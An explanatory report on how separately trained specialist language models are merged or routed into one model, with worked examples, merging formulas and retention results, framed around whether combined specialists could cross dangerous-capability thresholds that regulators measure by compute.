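# Combining Narrow Specialist AI Models into One with Broad Dangerous Capability

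## What would it mean for safe specialists to add up to a dangerous model?

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. To train it, a developer runs text through the model, measures its errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the errors. A long first stage of training on a broad mass of text produces a base model, which has some ability in many subjects. Anyone who has the base model's weights can then train it further on narrower material, such as mathematics problems or program code. This produces a specialist, a model that does better than its base model in one domain and often somewhat worse in others. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) turned a general chat model with seven billion weights into a mathematics specialist. Its average score on mathematics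 tests rose from 23.6 to 55.8, while its score for using software tools fell from 25.3 to 19.8.

Specialists are plentiful, and developers already combine them. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had passed three million models by 2026, and that most of them descend from a few base models. *Command A* (Cohere, 2025) describes how Cohere built a commercial model with 111 billion weights. The company trained six specialists separately, including ones for code, mathematics and safety, and merged them into a single model. It then trained six more from the result and merged again.

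Cohere trained all the parts itself and evaluated the finished model. The worry is about cases where nobody does both. Suppose three developers each release a specialist built from the same public base model. One is good at answering questions in a laboratory science, another at writing software, and the third at planning and tracking long projects. Each took too little computation to train to fall under any special legal duty. Each developer tested its own model, found that it could not get far with any seriously harmful project, and reasonably rated it low-risk. A fourth party then downloads all three and combines them. The combination might be able to do something dangerous that none of the three can do alone, and nobody may notice. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, a 2026 paper on technical ways to prevent merging, calls this sort of reuse a "governance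 gap", because merging after release can hide where a model came from and weaken the safety constraints its developers trained into it.

### Ways of combining models

The fourth party can combine the models in three ways. Weight merging computes one new set of weights from those of several parents (the models that go into a combination), most simply by averaging them, with no further training. An assembled mixture of experts is a larger network that holds a block from each parent side by side in every layer. A small component called a router selects which blocks process each piece of text. Routing between intact models keeps every parent whole and sends each question to the one that specialises in it.

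*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a merged model takes no more computing resources to run than one of its parents, whereas running several models side by side takes more. The three specialists in the example share a base model because the weights of such specialists usually stay close enough for averaging to work. Averaging networks that developers trained independently from scratch typically ruins them.

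Two other routes to a broad model resemble combination but work differently. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, the teacher, and doesn't need the teacher's weights. This can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers who made highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. But the teacher must already have the ability, so distillation is better suited to spreading a capability than to creating one. In joint training, a developer trains a single model on the data for every domain. This requires access to all the data, and it puts all the computation into one model, where a regulator who measures computation can see it. Combination, by contrast, reuses training that others have already paid for.

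Comparing combined specialists with a jointly trained model also shows how much performance is lost by combining them instead. Morrison and colleagues assembled specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety into a mixture of experts that averaged 49.1 across seven categories of test. A model they retrained jointly, which meant repeating the expensive middle stage of training, averaged 50.5. Weight merging did less well on customer-support tasks. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) found that merged specialists fell short of a jointly trained model, and that going from three specialists to four did not raise the average score.

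### Two thresholds, and the space between them

"Below the threshold" can mean two unrelated things. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. A capability threshold is a level of measured dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of a capability threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability" that signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones.

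Regulators use compute because it is a convenient stand-in for capability and risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it tracks both well enough to serve as a first filter for choosing which models deserve closer tests. Companies have instead written their safety frameworks around capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares the two approaches and notes that both deal with what developers must do as capability rises, but hardly address who may obtain that capability afterwards. This omission matters in the example, where the person of concern is downstream of the developer.

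Capability thresholds are specific, so a model can be over one and under the next. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026).

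A model can also exceed a capability threshold while staying under a compute threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure that a US executive order had used as a reporting threshold. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Part of the reason is that models gain much of their ability in the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve science problems and write code, and that the usual measure of a base model's quality does not capture these gains. Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical scores on that measure but reached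 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Conversely, a developer could use enough compute to cross the compute threshold on a model that only translates and comes nowhere near a dangerous ability.

The gap between the two thresholds matters a lot for combinations because averaging weights takes almost no compute. Combining models could in principle move the result over a capability threshold without noticeably increasing the compute total. Whether the parents' compute should count towards that total is a legal question, and the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* finds the answer unclear.

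### Three meanings of "broad dangerous capability"

Coverage is the number of different skills that one model or system has at a useful level. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a slightly more lenient definition, in which a group of eight models covers a task if at least one of them solves it. One of the eight was not the most accurate overall, but it answered chemistry questions that no other model in the group could. This definition can overstate a group's ability, since somebody still has to recognise which of the eight answers is right.

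Peak is the highest level a model reaches on a single skill. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that a model's peak could match what only a handful of experts can do now. Anthropic's higher threshold for biology concerns peak in this sense. If three specialist models each fall short of expert level in their own field, a combined model that only preserves their abilities also falls short in all three.

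The remaining sense concerns chained tasks, which succeed only if several steps needing different skills all succeed. Causing serious harm is usually more like carrying out a project than answering an exam question, so weakness in one skill can make the whole attempt fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems as "jagged", strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder, and notes that simple errors can derail them partway through a long task. The best systems it covered succeeded half the time on software development tasks lasting just over two hours, and reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Those lengths were doubling roughly every seven months, so the figures are already old. Specialists are jagged by design, and combining them might let each make up for the others' weaknesses.

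### A worked example

Suppose specialist A succeeds at skill X 80% of the time and at skill Y 20% of the time, and specialist B's rates are the reverse. A task requires one step of each skill. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other, the chance of finishing the task is the product of the success rates for the two steps.

| Model | Skill X | Skill Y | Peak | Both steps |
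|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Specialist B | 20% | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Combination that keeps both skills | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Combination that keeps part of each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The combination that keeps both skills finishes the task four times as often as either parent, although it does no better than the better parent on any single-skill test. A person who gave step X to A and step Y to B by hand would get the same success rate. The weaker combination also beats both parents on the whole task, even though it is clearly worse than A at X and worse than B at Y.

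A combination can lose some of each skill and still outperform both parents. Retention, *r*, is the combination's score on a skill divided by the score of the parent that specialises in it. If *r* is the same for both skills, the combination completes the task with probability (0.8*r*)², which is greater than either parent's 0.16 whenever *r* is greater than one half. This threshold depends on the scores chosen. If specialists score *h* on their own skill and *l* on the other, *r* must be greater than the square root of *l*/*h*. Specialists made from a strong base model may score higher outside their field, which would raise the threshold. If A scored 60% at Y, it would complete the task 48% of the time alone, and a combination would have to keep about 87% of each skill to do better.

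As a task requires more steps, a combined model's advantage over its parents grows, but its chance of completing the task falls. Suppose a task has four steps, each needing a different skill, and each of four specialists succeeds 80% of the time at its own skill and 20% of the time at the others. One specialist alone would complete the task about 0.6% of the time, and a combined model that kept every specialist's full ability would complete it 41% of the time. A combined model that succeeds 50% of the time at every skill would complete it 6% of the time, which is roughly ten times as often as its parents but still means failing fifteen times out of sixteen. Showing that a combined model is better than its parents therefore doesn't show that it is dangerous, and evidence of improvement is much easier to find than evidence of danger.

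Real steps will often not be independent. Some problems are hard at every step, so a model tends to succeed at both X and Y or fail at both. This hardly matters for the combination that keeps both skills. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it will complete both between 60% and 80% of the time, however the successes overlap, while a parent with rates of 80% and 20% can complete both at most 20% of the time. A weaker combination that succeeds at each step 50% of the time will complete both between zero and 50% of the time, so it could do worse than its parents. These limits assume that each skill is as reliable inside the chain as it was in testing. A model that handles Y well when given a clean problem may do worse when it has to work from its own slightly flawed answer to X.

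### What the experiments have to settle

How much skill a combined model keeps from its specialists has to be measured, and the results so far often support the worry. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, the mathematics specialist scored 55.8 on mathematics and 22.1 on code, and the code specialist scored 26.9 and 50.4, a pattern similar to A and B. The mixture of experts assembled from them scored 56.2 and 49.9, a retention of about 100% on both. Weight merging is less dependable. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested it on a small decision model and found that moving the weights halfway towards a specialist kept about 67% of the specialist's gain. If specialist A's score at X had risen from 20% to 80%, keeping two thirds of that gain would give 60%, a retention of 0.75, which is well above one half. Merging can work less well when the specialists are more narrowly specialised. In *Mixture-Trained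 Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from about 85 to below 50 as the code specialist's share of the merge grew, and no ratio recovered both skills in full.

The results on peak capability are much less alarming. Gilestro averaged three seven-billion-weight specialists and tested the merged model on hard puzzles and arithmetic. It scored 0.41 overall, the same as the best single specialist, because averaging dilutes what each parent contributes. Sending each question to the right intact specialist scored 0.50. On easier tasks, another merge beat every parent, by 0.87 to 0.81, but that score is an average over three kinds of task, and a model can raise it by being competent at all three without excelling at any. Similarly, on the hard tasks, the merge did better than the best specialist on its weakest kind of task, but since their overall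 scores were equal, it must have done worse on the others.

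## How are separately trained models combined?

The dilution that held back Gilestro's merged model follows from the arithmetic of averaging. Each weight has a fixed place in a model, so anyone can compare two models with the same layout weight by weight. Let θ₀ be the base model's full list of weights, and θ₁, θ₂, … θₙ the lists for *n* specialists made from it. Subtracting the base model's list from a specialist's gives that specialist's task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which records how far and in which direction further training moved each weight.

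### Formulas for merging weights

Plain averaging takes the mean of the parents at every place:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / *n*

Since each parent is the base model plus a task vector, their average is θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / *n*. A change present in only one parent therefore enters the merged model at 1/*n* of its strength, or one eighth if there are eight parents.

Task arithmetic replaces 1/*n* with a number λ that the person doing the merging can choose:

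θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Crisostomi (2026) explains in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that practitioners choose λ by testing the merged model on a validation set, a batch of questions they have put aside. If λ is 1, the merged model gets every specialist's changes at full strength. But where several specialists changed the same weight, their changes add up or cancel out, and this interference grows with the number of specialists. Task vectors can also be subtracted. For example, subtracting the task vector of a model trained on toxic text makes the base model less toxic.

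TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (2023), tries to stop the specialists' changes from cancelling each other out. It first trims each task vector by setting the smaller changes to zero, on the theory that they are mostly noise. Crisostomi reports that up to 80% of the changes can be removed without a significant loss of performance. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining changes from all the specialists to see whether the total is positive or negative. It averages only the changes with the same sign as the total, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model. Because the average includes only the specialists that agree, a change that only one specialist made is no longer diluted.

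DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins the task vectors at random. It sets each change to zero with probability *p*, often 0.9 or higher, and divides the remaining changes by 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.9, it removes about 90% of the changes and makes the rest ten times as large, so the expected value of each change stays the same. This works because each unit in a network adds up a very large number of weighted inputs, so the random removals and enlargements mostly balance out. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) checked this by comparing a model's representations of the same text at each layer before and after thinning. With 90% of the changes removed, the average similarity stayed above 0.95, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. Dropping changes without enlarging the rest usually gave worse results, and the gap widened as *p* rose.

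Thinning helps with merging because two specialists' changes rarely survive in the same place. At *p* = 0.9, both changes survive in only 1% of the places where both specialists had made one. Task arithmetic or TIES then combines the thinned task vectors.

The differences are easiest to see with two specialists and four weights. Here, TIES keeps the two largest changes from each specialist, DARE uses *p* = ½ and is followed by task arithmetic, and λ is 1 throughout. In the random draw shown, DARE keeps specialist A's changes to weights 1 and 4 and specialist B's changes to weights 2 and 3.

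| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Specialist A's change | +0.40 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Specialist B's change | 0 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Merged change: averaging | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Merged change: task arithmetic | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Merged change: TIES | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.30 | 0 |
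| Merged change: DARE, one draw | +0.80 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.04 |

Only A changed weight 1, from 0.50 to 0.90. Averaging halves the change, giving 0.70, while task arithmetic and TIES keep all of it. A and B made conflicting changes to weight 3. Averaging and task arithmetic produce values that neither specialist learned. TIES keeps A's change, which is larger, and discards B's. This leaves the merged weight 0.40 away from B's value, twice as far as averaging would, so B's skill suffers if weight 3 was important to it. The specialist with the larger change may not be the one that depends more on the weight. Song and Zheng point out that a specialist can dominate a merge simply because its developer trained it for longer or in larger steps. DARE's result is far off in this example, with one change doubled and another reversed, because four weights are far too few for random errors to balance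 out.

Conflicts can also involve patterns that stretch across many weights. The weights in a layer form a matrix, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits a specialist's changes to that matrix into simple patterns ranked by size. Crisostomi found that keeping only the largest 3% of these patterns lowered accuracy by about 1.5% on average across 20 image tasks. The merging method proposed in the thesis keeps the largest patterns from each specialist, adjusts them to minimize overlap between specialists, and adds them together.

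The choice of merging formula matters less than how the parent models relate to one another, and it may matter even less when the models are large. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight specialists using four methods: averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES. The models had between one billion and 64 billion weights, and the four methods performed very similarly at the larger sizes.

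### Why the parents need a common base model

All these formulas combine numbers that occupy the same place in each parent, so the parents must have the same architecture, including the number and width of their layers. In practice, the parents also need a common base model, because weights partway between those of two unrelated models tend to work poorly.

A model's loss measures its errors. Researchers can measure the loss at points along a straight line from one parent's weights to the other's, with the average of the two parents at the midpoint. The loss barrier is how far the highest loss on the line rises above the mean of the losses at the two ends. When there is almost no barrier, researchers say the models have linear mode connectivity, and averaging them does little harm to performance. A high barrier means the average can be useless, even if both parents are excellent.

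Song and Zheng give a limit on the damage. The average's loss exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most

(*K*/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the parents and *K* is a cap on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance quadruples the worst case. For specialists made from one base model, the distance is usually small and the limit low.

A low barrier means that the merged model will work, but it could still be clearly worse than the better parent. The formula only keeps the merged model's loss near the midpoint between its parents' losses, and a code specialist's loss on mathematics problems may be much higher than a mathematics specialist's.

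Averaging models trained from different random starting points raises a further problem, called permutation symmetry. For example, two small networks might each have two internal units. In the first, unit 1 responds to vertical lines and unit 2 to horizontal lines. The second has learned the same thing with the units in the opposite order. Both networks work, but averaging them gives two units that each respond weakly to both kinds of line, so the averaged network can't distinguish vertical from horizontal.

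A layer generally multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W* and applies a simple function to each result. Reordering the rows of *W*, and the columns of the next layer's matrix to match, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer with *d* units has *d*! (*d* factorial) orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. Two networks trained from scratch have almost no chance of ending up with the same ordering.

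Starting from a common base model avoids this problem, because the units already have their roles before the specialists are trained separately. Units seem to take on these roles early in training. Crisostomi describes an experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a vision network on the same data in different random orders. The copies ended up linearly connected if they had shared even a fairly short first stretch of training.

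Alignment methods try to correct the mismatch afterwards. One method, Git Re-Basin, reorders one network's units to match another's by comparing either their weights or their responses to the same inputs. Averaging the networks tends to shift the mean and spread of the units' activity away from normal, and a second technique, REPAIR, corrects this.

Crisostomi tested a newer alignment method on sets of five small vision networks, each trained from a different random start. For one common type of network, plain averaging produced a merged network that scored 10% on a ten-class test and 1% on a hundred-class test, no better than guessing. Alignment followed by REPAIR raised the scores to 69% and 46%. Wider networks merged better. But all five networks in a set had learned the same task, so alignment only had to recover a skill that each of them already had, which is easier than combining different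 skills from unrelated models.

The requirement for a common base model may loosen over time. Song and Zheng list recent methods that transfer a task vector from one version of a pretrained model to another, though these require an extra alignment step. For now, someone who downloads specialists from different model families can't expect merging their weights to produce a useful model.

### Why longer training makes merging harder

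Developers usually have to train a specialist for a long time to make it very good, but the further they take it from the base model, the worse it tends to merge. Crisostomi offers an explanation based on gradients. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights slightly the opposite way.

Suppose one developer trains a mathematics specialist and another trains a code specialist, and each takes a single step of size η using all of their data. If the gradients at the base model are *g*₁ for mathematics and *g*₂ for code, the task vectors are −η*g*₁ and −η*g*₂. Task arithmetic then gives

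θ₀ − λη(*g*₁ + *g*₂)

This is exactly where a single model would be after one step of size λη on both sets of data, so merging is equivalent to joint training in the one-step case.

The equivalence no longer holds at the second step. The mathematics specialist computes its second gradient at θ₀ − η*g*₁, a point reached without training on code, whereas a jointly trained model would compute it at θ₀ − λη(*g*₁ + *g*₂). Because the loss surface is curved, the two gradients differ by roughly the curvature times the distance between the points, which is proportional to η. The step multiplies this difference by η again, so the gap between the merged and jointly trained models is proportional to η². Crisostomi proves that the gap has this form, plus smaller terms, for any number of passes through the data. The gap builds up as training continues, with the correction for each task containing one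 term after two passes and 45 after ten.

In experiments on vision models, the effect was gradual. After ten passes through the training data, the direction of the task vectors still resembled their direction after the first pass, with a similarity above 0.6. Fully trained specialists were better at their own tasks than specialists that had made only one pass, but merging them gave no better results. The proof assumes that every training step uses all the data and has the same size, whereas developers normally use small random batches and vary the step size. Extending the proof to those conditions is an open problem.

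Language models can fail much more abruptly. According to Crisostomi, DARE depends on the changes being small, and if further training substantially continues the original training, dropping even a moderate share of the changes makes performance collapse. Morrison and colleagues similarly found that plain averaging produced a nearly useless model once the parents had been through mid-training, a long stage of further training on a large body of text from one domain. Weight merging is therefore least dependable for heavily trained specialists, which are also the most likely to have a rare and dangerous skill.

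### Assembling a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts avoids much of this conflict by keeping the specialists' changes apart. Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. An attention block lets each token (a word or part of a word) draw on information from other tokens. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, and the experts in a mixture are blocks of this second kind.

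The router keeps a list of numbers *r*ᵢ for each expert. It multiplies this list by the numbers that represent the token, *x*, to get a score, and selects the *k* experts with the highest scores. It also turns the scores into positive shares and adds up the chosen experts' outputs in those proportions:

*y* = sum over the chosen experts of (shareᵢ × *M*ᵢ(*x*))

where *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*. If weight 1 in the earlier example belonged to a feed-forward block, the assembled model would hold both 0.90 and 0.50, and the router would decide which to use for each token.

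The combined model still has only one set of attention blocks and one set of embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. The three main recipes differ in how they produce shared layers that suit every expert.

*MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) describes the steps of Branch-Train-MiX and provides free software that automates the assembly. Developers copy a base model several times and train each copy on a different domain. They then place the copies' feed-forward blocks side by side as experts, average all the other layers, and add new routers. Finally, they train either the whole model or only the routers, which takes less compute but gives slightly worse results. During this stage, a router may stop sending inputs to some experts, so developers can add a penalty for uneven use. Too large a penalty harms performance and makes training unstable.

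Full training at the end requires someone to have the data for every domain, and specialists' owners may be unable or unwilling to share theirs. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for this situation. Each owner starts from the same public model and builds a small mixture of two experts, both copied from that model's feed-forward blocks. The owner then freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains only the other expert on private data. The new expert learns to work with the public one and, indirectly, with every other expert trained in the same way. The frozen layers stay identical for all owners, so they don't need to be averaged.

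The owners also build the router in pieces. Each owner starts their expert's list *r*ᵢ from an average representation of documents in the private data, and refines it while training the expert. To assemble the router, they then only need to stack the lists. One weakness is that each private expert was trained to compete only with the public expert, not with the other private experts. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number to each private expert's score, so that the router doesn't choose it too often. Owners can also tune the finished router on public documents that resemble their private data. To remove an expert later, they delete its block and its list. The largest model in the study had 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active at a time.

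Morrison and colleagues found that freezing all the shared layers works badly in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions, use new special tokens and reason through problems. Their recipe, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), also trains each specialist as a mixture with two experts, but unfreezes the shared layers step by step:

1. During mid-training, developers freeze all the shared layers.
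2. During supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, they unfreeze the embeddings and the output layer. A tool-use specialist that skipped this step barely improved on its starting point.
3. During reinforcement learning, they unfreeze everything that is shared, including attention.

By the end of training, the specialists' shared layers have drifted apart, though less than if the developers had trained them freely throughout. The developers average these layers and place the experts alongside an "anchor" expert that preserves the original model's abilities. They then train only the routers, using 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from all the domains. Combining four specialists with the anchor in this way produced a model with five experts.

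FlexOlmo and BAR require every developer to train a specialist in a two-expert format agreed in advance, so someone who finds finished ordinary specialists online can't use either recipe as designed. Branch-Train-MiX accepts ordinary specialists if they come from the same base model, which makes it more relevant to combinations that the original developers never planned.

### Routing between intact models

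Branch-Train-Stitch, which Chamma and colleagues also describe, combines models without changing their original weights. It runs the base model and all the specialists in parallel and adds small trainable "stitch" layers that pass information between them. However, the computer must hold every model in full.

Full routing removes even these internal connections. A router, which could be a small classifier, another language model or a person, chooses a model, and that model answers as it normally would. Since only text passes between the parts, the models can have different architectures, sizes and ancestors, and the user doesn't need their weights if their owners offer them as an online service.

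This freedom depends on the system choosing one model's answer. Some systems instead blend the models' predictions for each next token. According to Song and Zheng, the original version of Branch-Train-Merge, a forerunner of Branch-Train-MiX, averaged the predictions of several specialists. Such blending requires all the models to divide text into the same tokens, which models from different families often don't do.

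| Method | What the parents must share | Extra training | Size of the result | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE | Architecture and, in practice, a base model | None | Same as one parent | Same as one parent |
| Alignment, then averaging | Architecture | Usually none | Same as one parent | Same as one parent |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Architecture and base model | Routers or the whole model | One set of shared layers, plus every parent's feed-forward blocks | Rises with the number of experts active per token |
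| FlexOlmo | Base model, frozen shared layers and training format | None required; router tuning is optional | As for Branch-Train-MiX, plus the public expert | As for Branch-Train-MiX |
| BAR | Base model and training format | Routers only, on 5% of the fine-tuning data | As for Branch-Train-MiX, plus the anchor expert | High: four of the five experts had to be active to keep nearly full performance |
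| Routing between intact models | Nothing except the ability to exchange text | None, or a small router | All the parents together | One parent per question, plus the router |

A person can also mix these methods. If two of the three downloaded specialists came from the same base model and the third came from another family, the fourth party could merge the first two and route each question to either the merged model or the third specialist.

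## How much of each specialist's skill survives?

A suitable method can preserve nearly all of each specialist's skill. Morrison and colleagues measured this for the five-expert mixture they built with BAR from a seven-billion-parameter chat model, using specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The safety specialist had learned to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

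| Skill | Starting model | Specialist | Combination | Retention | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 101% | 101% |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 99% | 99% |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 98% | 96% |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 99% | 99% |

Retention gives a combination credit for ability that the starting model already had. The last column is stricter, because it counts only the improvement that specialist training produced:

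share of gain kept = (combination − starting model) / (specialist − starting model)

The two measures agree here, but they can differ widely when the starting model is already good at a task, and researchers don't all use the same one.

The combined model averaged 49.1 overall, well above the best specialist's 39.3. Nearly all of the increase came from having four skills in one model. General reasoning rose only slightly, from 29.8 in the starting model to 30.8, and factual knowledge stayed at about 28.5. Conversation fell from 48.9 to 38.7, but the specialists had already dropped to between 38.1 and 42.5 before they were combined.

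Full joint retraining, which averaged 50.5, had its biggest advantage in code, where the retrained model scored 59.6. The combined model scored higher on safety, 94.0 to 90.4. Morrison and colleagues suggest that when one model learns everything in sequence, late reinforcement learning on mathematics and code weakens the refusals it learned earlier. Separate training avoids this, but only if the combined model includes a safety specialist. Without one, the same combination scored 74.9 on safety.

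The mathematics average hides a loss on harder problems. It covers GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The combined model beat the specialist on GSM8K, by 80.8 to 74.8, but scored 31.6 on MATH against the specialist's 36.8, or 86% as high. The MATH score also fell as experts were added, from 40.0 with only the mathematics expert and the anchor to 37.3 after code, 32.4 after tool use and 31.6 after safety. A second set of results in the paper gives 33.4 for the full mixture, so a difference of a point or two may be chance, but the total decline is larger. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts don't interfere with one another, which fits the category averages but not the MATH scores.

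Improving a specialist also improves the mixture. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics specialist raised its score by 13.9 points, and swapping the improved specialist into the mixture raised the mixture's score by 13.0. A better code specialist scored 20.7 points higher than its predecessor and raised the mixture's score by 16.5. In both cases the other skills changed by less than two points, and only the router needed retraining.

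### Why averaging loses more

Morrison and colleagues also trained conventional specialists on the same domains and averaged their weights. When these specialists had skipped mid-training, the merged model scored 36.9 overall, less than BAR's mathematics specialist alone. It scored 32.9 on mathematics and 25.1 on code, above the starting model but far below the specialists in the table. On tool use it scored 19.7, a retention of 42% relative to BAR's tool-use specialist, but a model with no tool-use training scored 19.6, so none of the skill had survived.

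Averaging specialists that had gone through mid-training produced a model that scored 6.5 overall, with 0.3 on mathematics, 0.4 on code and 0.1 on factual knowledge. This is merging collapse, in which combining good models produces one far worse than any of them.

Dilution can explain the first result but not the second. It pulls the merged model back towards the starting model, but it shouldn't lower the mathematics score to 0.3 when the starting model scored 23.6. Morrison and colleagues think that mid-training moved the specialists too far apart. Their mid-training could run for 50 billion tokens, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) nine times that of the fine-tuning that followed. This fits Song and Zheng's upper limit on merging damage, which grows with the square of the distance between the models being merged.

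Long training on one domain could change how a model solves problems, as well as how far its weights move. Song and Zheng cite work by Lubana and colleagues showing that two networks joined by a straight line of low loss tend to compute their answers in similar ways. Networks that rely on different internal features can't be joined like this, so averaging two specialists that solve problems differently may produce a model that can't use either method.

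BAR largely avoids both causes. Each specialist's main changes stay in its own expert blocks, so averaging can't dilute them. The shared attention layers, which are averaged, change only during reinforcement learning, when the learning rate is less than a thousandth of the mid-training rate.

If someone merged two heavily trained specialists and the resulting model collapsed, they would easily notice that it couldn't answer simple questions, discard it, and try something else. Partial loss of skill is harder to judge because the merged model still works and may look better or worse depending on the test.

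### Better base models, larger models and fewer parents

In the broadest controlled study of partial loss, from 2024, Yadav and colleagues made 384 merges of models from PaLM-2, a family of Google language models. They varied the base model, the model size, the merging method and the number of specialists, and repeated each setting with three random choices of specialists. The base was either the raw pretrained model or a version that had also been instruction-tuned, which means trained to carry out written requests across many tasks. The researchers left the specialists' own tasks out of that training.

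This table gives average retention for task arithmetic, by the number of weights in the model:

| Base model and number of parents | 1 billion | 8 billion | 24 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, two parents | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Raw, eight parents | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Instruction-tuned, two parents | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Instruction-tuned, eight parents | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

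(The paper's main text gives 0.39 and 0.86 as the eight-parent results for the eight-billion-weight models, but its full tables list those figures under one billion.)

The choice of base model made the largest difference. At eight billion weights, a merge of eight specialists kept less than half of their performance if they were trained from the raw base model and almost nine tenths if they were trained from the instruction-tuned one. Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning separates different abilities within the weights, so that changes for one task disturb the others less. A simpler explanation is that an instruction-tuned model can already do many of these tasks fairly well, so a merge would score well even if it lost much of what the specialists had added. The retention figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the study compares the merged model's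 score with the specialist's without subtracting the base model's.

Larger models also retained more skill, especially when the specialists were trained from the raw base, but there were exceptions. For example, plain averaging of eight instruction-tuned specialists retained 0.85 at eight billion weights and 0.77 at 24 billion. Merging more specialists usually reduced retention, though for instruction-tuned models most of the loss came between two specialists and four. At 64 billion weights, retention was 1.00 with two specialists, 0.91 with four, 0.90 with six and 0.93 with eight. Joint training on the same tasks retained 0.98 or 0.99.

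These tasks were easy by present standards. The specialists learned to tell whether a review was favourable, sort news by topic, recognise paraphrases, summarise articles and answer questions about short passages. On classification tasks, the model only had to give the correct label a higher probability than the alternatives. Most specialists trained for about 2,000 steps, so their weights had little opportunity to diverge. The study is good evidence about which factors help, but it can't show that a merge of eight specialists would keep 93% of a skill that takes long training to acquire.

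### An industrial merge with small losses

Cohere's Command A is a better test of merging on tasks of modern difficulty, since its specialists learned to write software, solve competition mathematics and answer questions from large collections of documents. The merged 111-billion-weight model scored 1.8% lower than the specialists on average. The great majority of scores were within 2.5% of the best specialist's, and some improved. Merging preserved document-based question answering and general ability best, and code worst. On most mathematics and reasoning tests, the merged model was within a few percentage points of the specialists.

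Cohere also published code scores for its code specialist and for the finished Command A:

| Code test | Specialist | Final model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs (MBPP+) | 87.0 | 86.2 | 99% |
| Database queries (Spider) | 85.5 | 79.5 | 93% |
| Translating COBOL into Python | 64.6 | 55.7 | 86% |
| Writing COBOL | 29.8 | 25.3 | 85% |
| Newer Python problems (LiveCodeBench) | 24.9 | 26.9 | 108% |
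| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 23.4 | 26.8 | 115% |

The company trained the model further after merging, mainly to improve its style, so the table shows the combined effect of both steps. The largest losses were in COBOL, an old programming language still used in business systems. Python appears in many kinds of training data, but COBOL is a narrow skill that the other specialists probably did little to reinforce. If that is the reason, an average loss of 1.8% is a poor guide to how much of a rare skill survives, and the skills of concern in this debate are rare.

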